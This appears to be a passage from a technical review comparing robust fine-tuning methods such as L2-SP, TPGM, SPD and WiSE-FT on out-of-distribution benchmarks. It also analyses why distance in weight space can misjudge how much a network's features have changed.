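None of these methods measures OOD accuracy during training, so their effect on it has to be tested on shifted data. In most published tests, they beat plain fine-tuning by between a fraction of a point and 16 points. ImageNet is a harder case because fine-tuning on it lowers accuracy on some variants to well below the zero-shot level. L2-SP recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and FTP and SPD recovered part of it. WiSE-FT and the version of TPGM that projects once, after training, recovered all of it.

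### DomainNet with a ResNet-50

In 2023, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks, one starting from CLIP's weights and the other from MoCo-v3's, on DomainNet's photographs and tested them on sketches, paintings, infographics and clipart. They also repeated the CLIP experiment with a tenth of the training images, about 11,000. The table also includes FTP, which Tian and colleagues tested later that year, and DiGraP, which Huang and colleagues tested in 2025. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then average OOD accuracy, in percent.

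| Method | CLIP, all data | CLIP, 10% of data | MoCo-v3, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.9 / 34.2 | 57.4 / 19.1 | 82.0 / 34.5 |
| Linear probe | 52.6 / 21.3 | 47.2 / 18.8 | 73.0 / 26.6 |
| Batch-norm layers and head only | 78.3 / 36.7 | 71.0 / 30.0 | 78.3 / 30.3 |
| LP-FT | 80.8 / 36.8 | 64.1 / 23.6 | 82.9 / 36.8 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 / 38.3 | 61.4 / 23.0 | 81.5 / 36.2 |
| MARS-SP | 77.2 / 28.2 | 52.5 / 16.3 | 81.9 / 36.5 |
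| TPGM | 83.6 / 39.7 | 73.2 / 30.4 | 82.7 / 36.9 |
| FTP | 84.2 / 39.9 | 72.9 / 29.8 | 82.2 / 37.6 |
| DiGraP | – | – | 82.2 / 38.0 |

When CLIP was fine-tuned on all the data, L2-SP raised average OOD accuracy by 4.1 points and TPGM raised it by 5.5. Both also raised ID accuracy. TPGM's OOD lead came entirely from infographics, where it scored 28.7% against L2-SP's 23.0%. L2-SP was very slightly ahead on average across the other three domains.

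The tuning also gave TPGM an advantage. Tian and colleagues tried five learning rates for TPGM and chose 0.01, but they ran L2-SP only at 0.001, the best rate for plain fine-tuning. L2-SP might also have tolerated a higher rate, since it pulls the weights toward θ0.

Learned limits helped much more when data were scarce. With a tenth of the images, TPGM's gain over plain fine-tuning grew to 11.3 points, while L2-SP's stayed at about four. But training only the head and the batch-norm layers, a far simpler method, nearly matched TPGM, with 30.0% OOD accuracy against 30.4% for TPGM and 29.8% for FTP. Batch-norm layers rescale and shift a network's activations and hold well under 1% of its weights, so most of the benefit in this setting came from leaving most of the network unchanged, which requires no radii. With all the data, the batch-norm method trailed TPGM by five points on ID accuracy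 and three on OOD accuracy, so TPGM's advantage is that it adapted to both amounts of data.

MARS-SP probably scored poorly with CLIP because its radius was badly tuned. A large enough radius never affects training, so a well-tuned MARS-SP should at least match plain fine-tuning on ID data. It scored 77.2%, compared with 80.9% for plain fine-tuning, which suggests that the radii tried were too small. The scores are therefore weak evidence against sharing one radius between layers.

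These runs also show no sign that plain fine-tuning reduced OOD accuracy. It beat linear probing on OOD data by 13 points with CLIP and by 8 with MoCo-v3. CLIP's zero-shot classifier would be a stricter reference, but the comparison doesn't include it. The table shows that L2-SP, TPGM and FTP made fine-tuning generalise better to new image styles, but not that they prevented a loss of accuracy.

### DomainNet with a vision transformer

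Tian and colleagues ran a broader DomainNet test for the SPD paper in 2024. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-Base on each of the six domains in turn and tested it on the other five.

| Fine-tuned on | ID, AdamW (%) | ID, L2-SP (%) | ID, SPD (%) | OOD, AdamW (%) | OOD, L2-SP (%) | OOD, SPD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84.8 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 45.9 |
| Clipart | 79.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
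| Paintings | 74.9 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 35.5 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Sketches | 72.3 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Quick doodles | 68.7 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Infographics | 52.7 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 40.8 |

(For SPD on paintings, the paper prints an OOD average of 36.9%, but its own columns average 39.6%.)

SPD improved OOD accuracy by 4 to 12 points in every row, and it improved ID accuracy in every row except quick doodles. L2-SP's OOD accuracy stayed within about two points of AdamW's and was sometimes lower.

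Part of SPD's gain may come from the length of the AdamW runs, which lasted 60 epochs. In another experiment in the same paper, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on clipart for 30 epochs without a penalty, and the model averaged 41.3% on photographs, sketches, paintings and doodles. On the same domains, the 60-epoch runs averaged 38.9% with AdamW and 43.9% with SPD. Halving the training time thus gave about half of SPD's improvement, with no loss of ID accuracy. This comparison is rough because the two unpenalised runs may also have differed in weight decay. SPD still helped in the shorter runs, by up to 4.3 points at its strongest setting.

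Gains were much smaller when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-Base on photographs in 2025. OOD accuracy, averaged over four domains and excluding doodles, was 49.8% for plain fine-tuning, 49.9% for L2-SP, 49.6% for FTP and 51.3% for DiGraP. ID accuracy was between 86.2% and 86.7% for all four methods.

FTP's effect on a given domain also depended on the architecture. On infographics, it gained eight points over plain fine-tuning with CLIP's ResNet-50 but lost 2.6 with the transformer. The transformer also lost 3.1 points on paintings, though it gained on sketches and clipart.

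### ImageNet

There are two sets of results for CLIP ViT-Base fine-tuned on ImageNet. The TPGM paper (2023) averages OOD accuracy over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The FTP paper (2023) and the SPD paper (2024) use the same baseline scores as each other and also include ImageNet-V2 in the average. The last column below shows their averages recalculated over TPGM's three test sets.

| Method | TPGM paper, ID (%) | TPGM paper, OOD on three sets (%) | SPD paper, ID (%) | SPD paper, OOD on four sets (%) | SPD paper, OOD on three sets (%) |
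|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 44.3 | 67.7 | 48.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.2 | 40.6 | 83.7 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 40.4 | 83.4 | 46.1 | 37.0 |
| LP-FT | 83.5 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 46.6 | 37.8 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 | – | – | – |
| FTP | – | – | 84.2 | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| SPD | – | – | 84.2 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 50.7 | 80.9 | 55.8 | 50.2 |

(The table again uses the averages of the papers' own columns. For WiSE-FT, the papers print 55.6%.)

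L2-SP made practically no difference in either set of results. SPD's average over the four test sets is higher than the zero-shot model's because it scored higher on ImageNet-V2 (74.8% against 61.4%) and ImageNet-Sketch (51.2% against 45.5%). It scored lower than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A (25.4% against 30.6%) and ImageNet-R (49.1% against 56.8%), recovering about 44% of the accuracy that plain fine-tuning had lost on each. Without ImageNet-V2, whose shift is very mild, SPD's average falls below the zero-shot average.

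WiSE-FT beat the zero-shot model on every variant in both sets of results but lost two to three points of ID accuracy. TPGM also beat the zero-shot model on every variant, and it lost no ID accuracy. TPGM here was a layer-by-layer form of WiSE-FT, so the best ImageNet results all came from mixing weights after training. The SPD paper leaves TPGM out of its ImageNet comparison. When each result is compared with the plain baseline from the same paper, TPGM gained 8.0 points on the three shared test sets, FTP 4.7 and SPD 5.2.

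Tian and colleagues combined the two approaches by averaging the SPD-trained model with the pretrained one, reaching 81.7% ID and 56.5% on the four OOD sets. Doing the same with the plain model gave 80.9% and 55.8%. Averaging therefore reduced SPD's OOD advantage from 4.2 points to 0.7. FTP kept more of its ID advantage, reaching 82.6% ID and 56.2% OOD after averaging. Yuan and colleagues also reported in 2025 that averaging added to the benefit of their method, which penalises changes in the model's outputs.

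### Choosing the strength by ID accuracy

The ImageNet result for L2-SP may depend on how Tian and colleagues chose the penalty's strength. They tried 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for the TPGM paper, and the FTP paper lists the weakest of these, 10⁻⁵, as the value they used. If the penalty acted as a separate step at their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it would have closed at most 0.003% of the gap to θ0 over all of training, making the method nearly identical to plain fine-tuning.

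Practitioners usually pick the regularization strength that gives the highest accuracy on ID validation data. This works when ID and OOD accuracy rise together, as they did for TPGM on a tenth of DomainNet. It can fail badly when moving away from θ0 helps one and harms the other. In the TPGM paper, averaging θ0 and the fine-tuned weights equally on ImageNet lowered ID accuracy by 2.1 points and raised OOD accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with the fine-tuned model. Choosing the mixing ratio by ID accuracy alone would probably have kept the weights close to the fine-tuned model and missed much of that OOD gain.

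In the SPD paper's sweep on clipart, no L2-SP strength raised OOD accuracy by more than half a point, so a poor choice of strength does not fully explain L2-SP's results.

Different selection rules can also make a comparison between methods unfair. In the FTP paper, Tian and colleagues report the WiSE-FT ratio with the best average over ImageNet and its four variants, so they used OOD test data to choose it. They chose SPD's strength using ID validation data. The bias is probably small, because the fixed ratio of 0.5 in the TPGM paper gave almost the same average on the three shared test sets (50.7% against 50.2%).

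### Per-layer limits and WiSE-FT at equal ID accuracy

A fairer test compares methods at the same ID accuracy. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with TPGM-C, their version with the extra penalty on the radii. The table shows the results for CLIP's ViT-Base and ViT-Large, with OOD accuracy averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | ViT-Base, ID (%) | ViT-Base, OOD (%) | ViT-Large, ID (%) | ViT-Large, OOD (%) |
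|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.2 | 40.6 | 87.2 | 58.2 |
| WiSE-FT, ratio 0.5 | 82.1 | 50.7 | 85.3 | 66.2 |
| TPGM-C | 82.4 | 51.4 | 86.0 | 66.9 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 | 87.0 | 66.0 |

On ViT-Base, TPGM-C beat WiSE-FT by about 0.7 points on each of the three test sets, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs. Its ID accuracy was 0.3 points higher. Tian and colleagues varied the WiSE-FT ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 and the strength of TPGM's extra penalty, and TPGM gave the better trade-off throughout.

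Separate ratios have a small advantage over a single ratio. On ViT-Base, a single ratio of 0.5 achieved over 90% of TPGM-C's improvement. Separate ratios seem more useful when ID accuracy matters most. On ViT-Large, TPGM without the extra penalty nearly matched WiSE-FT's OOD accuracy, and its ID accuracy was 1.7 points higher.

It is less clear why separate ratios help. The learned ratios may protect the layers that matter most for OOD accuracy, or about 150 adjustable numbers may simply fit ID validation data better than one. Shuffling the learned ratios among the layers would help distinguish these explanations.

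### Segmentation of corrupted images

The gains are largest on Corrupted PASCAL-Context. The network combines an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet, with a randomly initialised decoder that labels each pixel. The scores below are mean intersection over union, given for clean images and as an average over the four corruptions. They come from the FTP paper (2023), except SPD's, which Tian and colleagues added in 2024. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network.

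| Method | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| MARS-SP | 66.2 | 43.6 |
| Smaller learning rates in lower layers | 72.1 | 54.5 |
| Adapters | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| TPGM | 72.6 | 57.0 |
| FTP | 73.8 | 58.4 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 |

L2-SP works well on corrupted images, where it gained 12.7 points to SPD's 16.1 and nearly matched TPGM. The regularization strengths that help on clean images also help on corrupted ones, so the strength can be chosen by ID accuracy.

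Some of the improvement on corrupted images reflects better segmentation overall, since clean scores also rose by up to eight points. But the models also became more robust relative to their clean scores. Plain fine-tuning kept 67% of its clean score under corruption, while L2-SP kept 77% and SPD kept 81%. More than half of SPD's lead over FTP came from one corruption, Gaussian noise, where SPD scored 44.2% and FTP scored 40.3%.

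Smaller learning rates and adapters preserved out-of-distribution accuracy nearly as well as L2-SP, without explicitly limiting how far the weights could move from their pretrained values. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restraining the pretrained encoder, by any means, while a new decoder learns. That would fit the feature-distortion account, in which a randomly initialized head causes most of the damage to the pretrained features.

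Tian and colleagues found smaller gains in labelling human body parts. The average score on corrupted images rose from 46.6% with plain fine-tuning to 49.1% with L2-SP, 51.0% with TPGM and 52.1% with FTP.

### Tasks on which the pretrained model starts low

Fine-tuning usually lowers OOD accuracy, but in visual question answering it greatly improves it. The standard experiment fine-tunes PaliGemma with LoRA on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, and tests it on nine OOD datasets. Six "near" datasets are variants of VQAv2, for example with reworded questions or edited images. Three "far" datasets come from other sources and require the model to read text in images, interpret poor-quality photographs or use outside knowledge.

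The scores below come from Huang et al. (2025), except SPD's, which come from Tian et al. (2024). L2-SP has no separate row because it reduces to ordinary weight decay under LoRA.

| Method | VQAv2 (%) | Near OOD (%) | Far OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 |
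| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 |
| DiGraP | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.8 |

SPD and DiGraP are practically tied, about one point above plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT is worse than plain fine-tuning on every dataset. When the pretrained model does badly and the fine-tuned one does well, averaging the two loses useful learning from fine-tuning. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) likewise found that, in image classification, averaging the weights equally improved every fine-tuned baseline on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made the baselines worse on iWildCam, where it is weak.

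FTP's result is the odd one. With κ = 0, its weakest setting, it lost 4.5 points on VQAv2 and almost three on the near datasets but gained over four on the far ones. Huang and colleagues do not explain the gain on the far datasets, where the zero-shot model is so poor that there seems to be little to preserve.

A low zero-shot score may understate what the pretrained model can do, because the model may give the right answer in a form that is scored as wrong. This almost certainly happened with LLaVA-7B, which was built to answer questions about images but scored only 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning. If PaliGemma's weights already support reading text in images, a tight limit on how far they move could preserve that ability while fine-tuning teaches the expected form of answer.

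FTP was less successful on another task. Huang and colleagues also turned DomainNet into a question-answering task by asking "What is in the image?" and fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on the photographs. Average OOD accuracy was 44.3% before fine-tuning, 51.5% after plain fine-tuning, 52.1% with DiGraP and 43.4% with FTP. FTP's ID accuracy was also eight points lower than plain fine-tuning's, so its limits were evidently too tight for this task.

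In the one text-only test in the DiGraP paper, the methods had little effect. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. Average OOD accuracy was 53.1% for both plain fine-tuning and FTP, 52.4% for L2-SP and 53.5% for DiGraP.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be pooled

The choice of test sets can change a ranking. Including ImageNet-V2 changes the order of SPD and the zero-shot model, and including quick doodles has a similar effect on DomainNet comparisons. After fine-tuning on photographs, SPD's published OOD average is 45.9% with doodles, while DiGraP's is 51.3% without them. Comparing these two averages would wrongly rank DiGraP above SPD, which averages 54.5% without doodles.

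Even the corrected comparison is unreliable, because the training recipes differ. On the same four domains, plain fine-tuning scored 47.0% in the SPD paper and 49.8% in the DiGraP paper. On ImageNet-A, it scored 26.5% in the TPGM paper and 21.4% in the FTP paper. That five-point difference is larger than SPD's gain on ImageNet-A.

The set of allowed classes matters even more. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) repeats the WiSE-FT scores reported by Wortsman and colleagues, who restricted predictions on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R to the 200 classes each dataset contains. In the TPGM paper, Tian and colleagues let the model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

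| Test set | WiSE-FT, original scores (%) | WiSE-FT, TPGM paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 36.1 |

The scores agree to within a point wherever the classes are the same and differ by 16 or 17 points where they are not.

Comparisons within one table avoid most of these problems, but many rows in these tables are copied between papers. The FTP and SPD papers print the same wrong averages for plain fine-tuning and WiSE-FT on ImageNet. For the PaliGemma experiment, the SPD paper gives a batch size of 16 and the DiGraP paper gives 128, although the baseline scores are identical to two decimal places. Reusing baselines saves computation, but a badly tuned baseline can then persist through several papers, and agreement between those papers counts as only one result.

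### Who ran the tests

Most of the OOD evidence for learned projection and selective decay comes from Kira's group at Georgia Tech, which developed TPGM (with researchers from Meta), FTP, SPD and DiGraP. The group's later benchmarks include these methods as baselines, but those comparisons are not independent replications.

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on the ten question-answering datasets described above. They concluded that SPD was best on ID data, near shifts and the overall OOD average, and FTP on far shifts. Their scores for the zero-shot model and the older methods match those in the DiGraP paper, so the study mainly adds analysis of the same runs.

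For a comparison in *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches, on ImageNet.

| Method | ID (%) | Average OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 57.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.6 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 57.6 |
| SPD | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 58.1 |

As in the earlier ImageNet tests, WiSE-FT has the highest OOD accuracy and the lowest ID accuracy among the fine-tuned models, but the differences are much smaller. Plain fine-tuning lost less than one point of OOD accuracy, and TPGM and SPD recovered it but lost about one point of ID accuracy. TPGM made this small difference while keeping the weights much closer to θ0. Chopra and colleagues measured their distance from θ0 at 11% of the size of the pretrained weights, compared with 38% for plain fine-tuning.

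Evidence from other groups is stronger for L2-SP and for projection with hand-set radii. Li, Gouk, Harvey and their colleagues tested these in separate studies, though not under distribution shift. Recent work on CLIP often uses other baselines. For instance, the 2026 study of sparse autoencoders compares its method with WiSE-FT and four methods that change the training objective or use CLIP's text encoder. The best way to find out how much the learned limits add would be for another group to rerun TPGM, FTP and SPD against freshly tuned L2-SP and early-stopping baselines.

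## Why might weight distance misjudge what has changed in a network?

L2-SP, projection and SPD all control how far the weights move. But keeping the pretrained features means limiting how much the features change, which depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its length.

Let δ = θ − θ0 be the displacement of the weights. For an input x, the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the weights, taken at θ0. A small displacement changes the features by about J(x)δ. Squaring the length of this change and averaging over N inputs gives the feature distance,

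d ≈ δᵀGδ, where G = (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ).

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for linearised networks, which are first-order approximations of the original networks around θ0. The expression is exact for linearised networks but holds for ordinary ones only while δ is small.

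Squared weight distance, δᵀδ, is the same formula with the identity matrix in place of G. This substitution would be harmless if every direction in weight space affected the features equally. But suppose a network has two weights and G = diag(100, 0.01). A step of 0.1 in the first weight changes the squared feature distance by 100 × 0.1² = 1, while a step of 1 in the second changes it by 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The second step is ten times as long but has a hundredth of the effect. L2-SP would still penalise the second step a hundred times as heavily, and projection to a radius of 0.5 would halve that step while leaving the first unchanged.

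G also depends on the inputs. In the feature-distortion example, the encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, so its Jacobian is (x₁, x₂). The training input (1, 0) gives G = diag(1, 0), and the shifted input (0, 1) gives G = diag(0, 1). Changing b₂ therefore has no effect on the feature in the training data, but it alters the feature of any input with nonzero x₂. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which first-layer weights can change in any direction that the observed inputs do not span without changing the network's outputs on those inputs.

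### Large distances with no change in the function

Weight distance can be large even when what a network computes has not changed. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing what the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to criticise common measures of how flat a loss minimum is.

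A single neuron with input x, incoming weight u and outgoing weight v outputs v·max(0, ux). The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but are about 9 units apart. The same is true of (c, 1/c) for any positive c, and its distance from (1, 1) grows without limit as c increases.

The same step also changes the output by different amounts in the two settings. With x = 1, both start with an output of 1. Raising v by 0.1 takes the output to 1.1 at (1, 1), but to 2 at (10, 0.1). At (10, 0.1), raising u by 1 takes the output only to 1.1. Two layers of mismatched size are therefore enough to produce the same imbalance as in the example with G = diag(100, 0.01), where the squared output change is 1 for the short step and 0.01 for the long one.

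Fine-tuning is unlikely to move the weights far along the symmetry, because the loss is constant in that direction and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For this neuron, gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so training that starts at (1, 1) cannot reach (10, 0.1). Adam, large steps and weight decay can cause some drift. The unequal sensitivity matters more in practice, because it affects training from the first step.

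Exact rescaling works only with activations that scale as ReLU does, so it fails for sigmoid and tanh, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Swapping two neurons along with all their connections preserves the network's outputs for any activation. Rescaling also fails for the smooth activation in CLIP's vision transformers, but their attention layers can be rescaled in another way. Attention scores depend on products of "queries" and "keys", so multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the scores unchanged. A layer followed by batch normalization can be rescaled without adjusting any other weights, because the normalization removes the change of scale, according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021). Doubling such a layer's weights moves them by a distance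 equal to their pretrained norm without changing the network's outputs.

A pretraining experiment in *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) shows a similar gap without any deliberate rescaling. It compared two runs that differed only in a small injection of data, using a pair of runs with different random seeds as a baseline. The injection moved the final weights by 235, or 44% of the distance between the seed runs. But the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between two models, was only 3% of the barrier between the seed runs. The two models had no detectable difference in held-out loss, though they could still differ in ways that neither measure captures.

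### The ratio of the two distances changes during training

Weight distance would still be useful if it converted to output distance at a fixed rate, since a user could then tune one to control the other. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) looked for such a rate in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, saved its weights and outputs throughout training, and compared the two distances between individual updates, between epochs and from the starting point.

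Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the outputs much more than it did later. The ratio of output change to weight change settled only around the time that test error stopped improving. The weights' distance from their starting point had a clear positive relationship with output distance, but that relationship changed during training. For most of training, epochs in which the weights moved further tended to change the outputs less.

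This network started from random weights, and the ratio may be steadier in fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. Distance from the start, the measurement that matters most for L2-SP and projection, was also the most consistent of the three. Still, the results are a reason not to compare weight distances across stages of training. Removing batch normalization or weight decay also changed the pattern, which is a reason not to compare distances across training recipes.

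Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of direction more directly. They moved a pretrained CLIP model by 2% of the size of its weights along ten random directions, derived in turn from the weights, the features, the class scores and the output function. Accuracy on shifted data held up consistently only for the directions derived from the output function, so moving the weights the same distance had different effects depending on the direction. However, they explain little about how they constructed the directions, and the result supports the output-based penalty they propose.

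### What a small weight distance guarantees

Weight distance does have a mathematical argument in its favour. If two networks have identical weights, they agree on every input, and if their weights are close enough, they nearly agree. With two linear layers W₁ and W₂ that change by E₁ and E₂, the product changes by

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁.

Each term contains at least one of the changes, so the total is small when both layers change little. If either layer changes a lot, the total is no longer guaranteed to be small, which is a reason to limit the change in every layer.

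Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give a known bound for fully connected ReLU networks:

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ0(x)‖₁ ≤ (W‖x‖∞ + 1) W L² Rᴸ⁻¹ ‖θ − θ0‖∞.

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. L is the number of layers, W is the largest number of units in any layer, R is a limit on the norm of each weight matrix, and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input value. The last factor is the largest change in any single weight, which never exceeds the weight distance.

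The bound covers every input of a given size, including kinds of image nobody has collected, and computing it takes no data. A penalty on feature distance is measured on particular inputs, so it may miss changes that affect others. In the feature-distortion example, a penalty measured on the training input (1, 0) would let b₂ move freely, while a limit on weight distance restricts b₂ whether or not any input depends on it.

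The guarantee is far too weak for the distances that occur in fine-tuning. For a network with 10 layers of 100 units, R = 2 and inputs no larger than 1, the bound multiplies the weight change by about 5 × 10⁸. It therefore guarantees a total output change below 1 only if no weight moves by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A single Adam step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ typically moves a weight ten thousand times as far.

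Most of the bound's looseness comes from multiplying worst cases. The factor Rᴸ⁻¹ assumes that a change in one layer points in exactly the direction that the other layers amplify most. In a real network, these directions rarely align, and ReLU blocks part of the signal. Rescaling can loosen the bound further by increasing both R and the distance without changing the function. Gonon and colleagues show that rescaling can make such bounds arbitrarily loose.

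A small enough weight distance implies a small change in the outputs, but a large distance doesn't imply a large change, as the rescaled neuron shows. SPD's shorter distance from θ0 on DomainNet is therefore consistent with better feature preservation but doesn't prove it.

The Lipschitz argument that Tian and colleagues gave for FTP limits how much the difference between the two models' features can vary from one input to another, without limiting the size of that difference. For example, adding the same number to a bias in the last layer shifts that feature equally for every input, so their constant L stays at zero even if the feature distance is arbitrarily large.

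Gonon and colleagues propose a distance that rescaling does not change. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, then add up the absolute differences between the two networks' products. The neurons (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so the distance between them is zero. Changing the second neuron to (10, 0.2) raises its product to 2 and gives a distance of 1, which equals the change in its output at x = 1. In general, the output change is at most this distance times the larger of ‖x‖∞ and 1.

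The bound holds only if no weight changes sign, and it covers convolutions and skip connections but not attention. It is also harder to use in fine-tuning than in pruning, the application tested in the paper. Two passes through the network give the exact distance after pruning, which only shrinks weights, but they give only a lower limit after fine-tuning, which makes some weights larger and others smaller. The paper doesn't show that the bound is a ready replacement for L2-SP on CLIP's transformers.

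### Fisher weighting as a local correction

If the trouble is that weight distance ignores G, an obvious remedy is to put an estimate of G back. Fisher weighting does nearly this. For a classifier, the natural measure of output change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities before and after. Benjamin and colleagues point out that its second-order approximation is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

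where F is the Fisher information matrix. F has the same structure as G, except that it measures changes in the predicted probabilities where G measures squared changes in the features. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F.

The single-neuron example shows which errors in weight distance the diagonal of G corrects and which it misses. At (1, 1) with an input of 1, every entry of G is 1. The table compares two displacements of equal length.

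| Change to (u, v) | New output | Actual squared change | Full G | Diagonal of G | Squared weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.21 | 0.0441 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The full matrix separates a change that matters from one that almost cancels, but its diagonal can't, because whether two changes cancel depends on the off-diagonal entries. The diagonal does correct for the scale of the layers. If we rescale the neuron to (10, 0.1), the first displacement becomes (1, 0.01), and its squared weight distance rises from 0.02 to 1.0001. The diagonal entries become 0.01 and 100, so the weighted distance is still 0.02.

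Storing the full matrix is impractical because, for an encoder with 86 million weights, it would have more than 7 × 10¹⁵ entries. Porrello and colleagues use an intermediate form called KFAC, which ignores interactions between layers and approximates those within each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs then needs about 1.2 million numbers instead of 350 billion.

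Their experiment suggests that the off-diagonal entries matter. They fine-tuned linearised versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on eight image datasets, added all eight weight changes to θ0 and tested the combined model on every dataset. The penalties they tested discouraged each run from changing the model's features on the other seven datasets. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no penalty, 80.1% with a diagonal penalty and 85.8% with a KFAC penalty. A method that used the other datasets' images directly reached 85.0%. These results show the value of a better estimate of G, but the study did not test plain L2-SP, so they don't show how well penalising weight distance alone would have worked. It also did not measure accuracy under distribution shift.

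Every version of this remedy needs inputs at least once, and the choice of inputs determines what it protects. For example, the Fisher penalty that Li and colleagues computed on source images reduced forgetting of the source task. If a model's training data are private, users have to find substitutes. Porrello and colleagues found that 128 to 256 images per dataset were enough, and they suggest that developers publish the matrices computed from such inputs along with the pretrained weights.

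The approximation is also local. Dinh and colleagues note that the relation between a change in the weights and a change in behaviour varies across weight space, so a matrix computed at θ0 becomes outdated as training moves away. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, checked a closely related formula, which predicts the rise in pretraining loss as

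½ ‖δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of δ. They fine-tuned language models with 60 million parameters on computer code. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but at higher ones it increasingly overestimated the loss. An overestimate is the safer kind of error for a penalty, though it may hold back useful changes.

With suitable inputs, one can also measure the change in the network's outputs directly at the current weights instead of approximating it. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate output distance to within a few percent. This requires keeping those examples during training and repeatedly computing the network's outputs on them, which a stored matrix avoids.

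### Features that have changed and features that are lost

A perfect measure of feature distance would still leave a problem, because features can change a great deal without losing any information. Suppose the last layer of an encoder passes on two independent signals a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its features are (a, b). Consider two ways in which fine-tuning could change this layer:

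| Change | New features | Feature distance | Weight distance | Can a new linear probe recover b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | (−b, a) | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Delete the second feature | (a, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |

G is the identity here, so squared weight distance equals feature distance. Both distances are larger for the rotation, even though it is harmless. If the old head computed the score w·h from features h, and a rotation Q turns h into Qh, then a new head Qw gives the same score, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. A new head can compensate for any invertible linear change of the features, but it can't restore a signal that the encoder no longer passes on.

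A rotation therefore reduces accuracy for someone who relies on CLIP's zero-shot classifier, but not for someone who trains a new head for every task, as Mukhoti and colleagues did to measure forgetting. Repairing a rotation is less simple inside the network. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) reports that rotating a model's internal activations can still change what the remaining layers do, even though all the distances between the activations stay the same.

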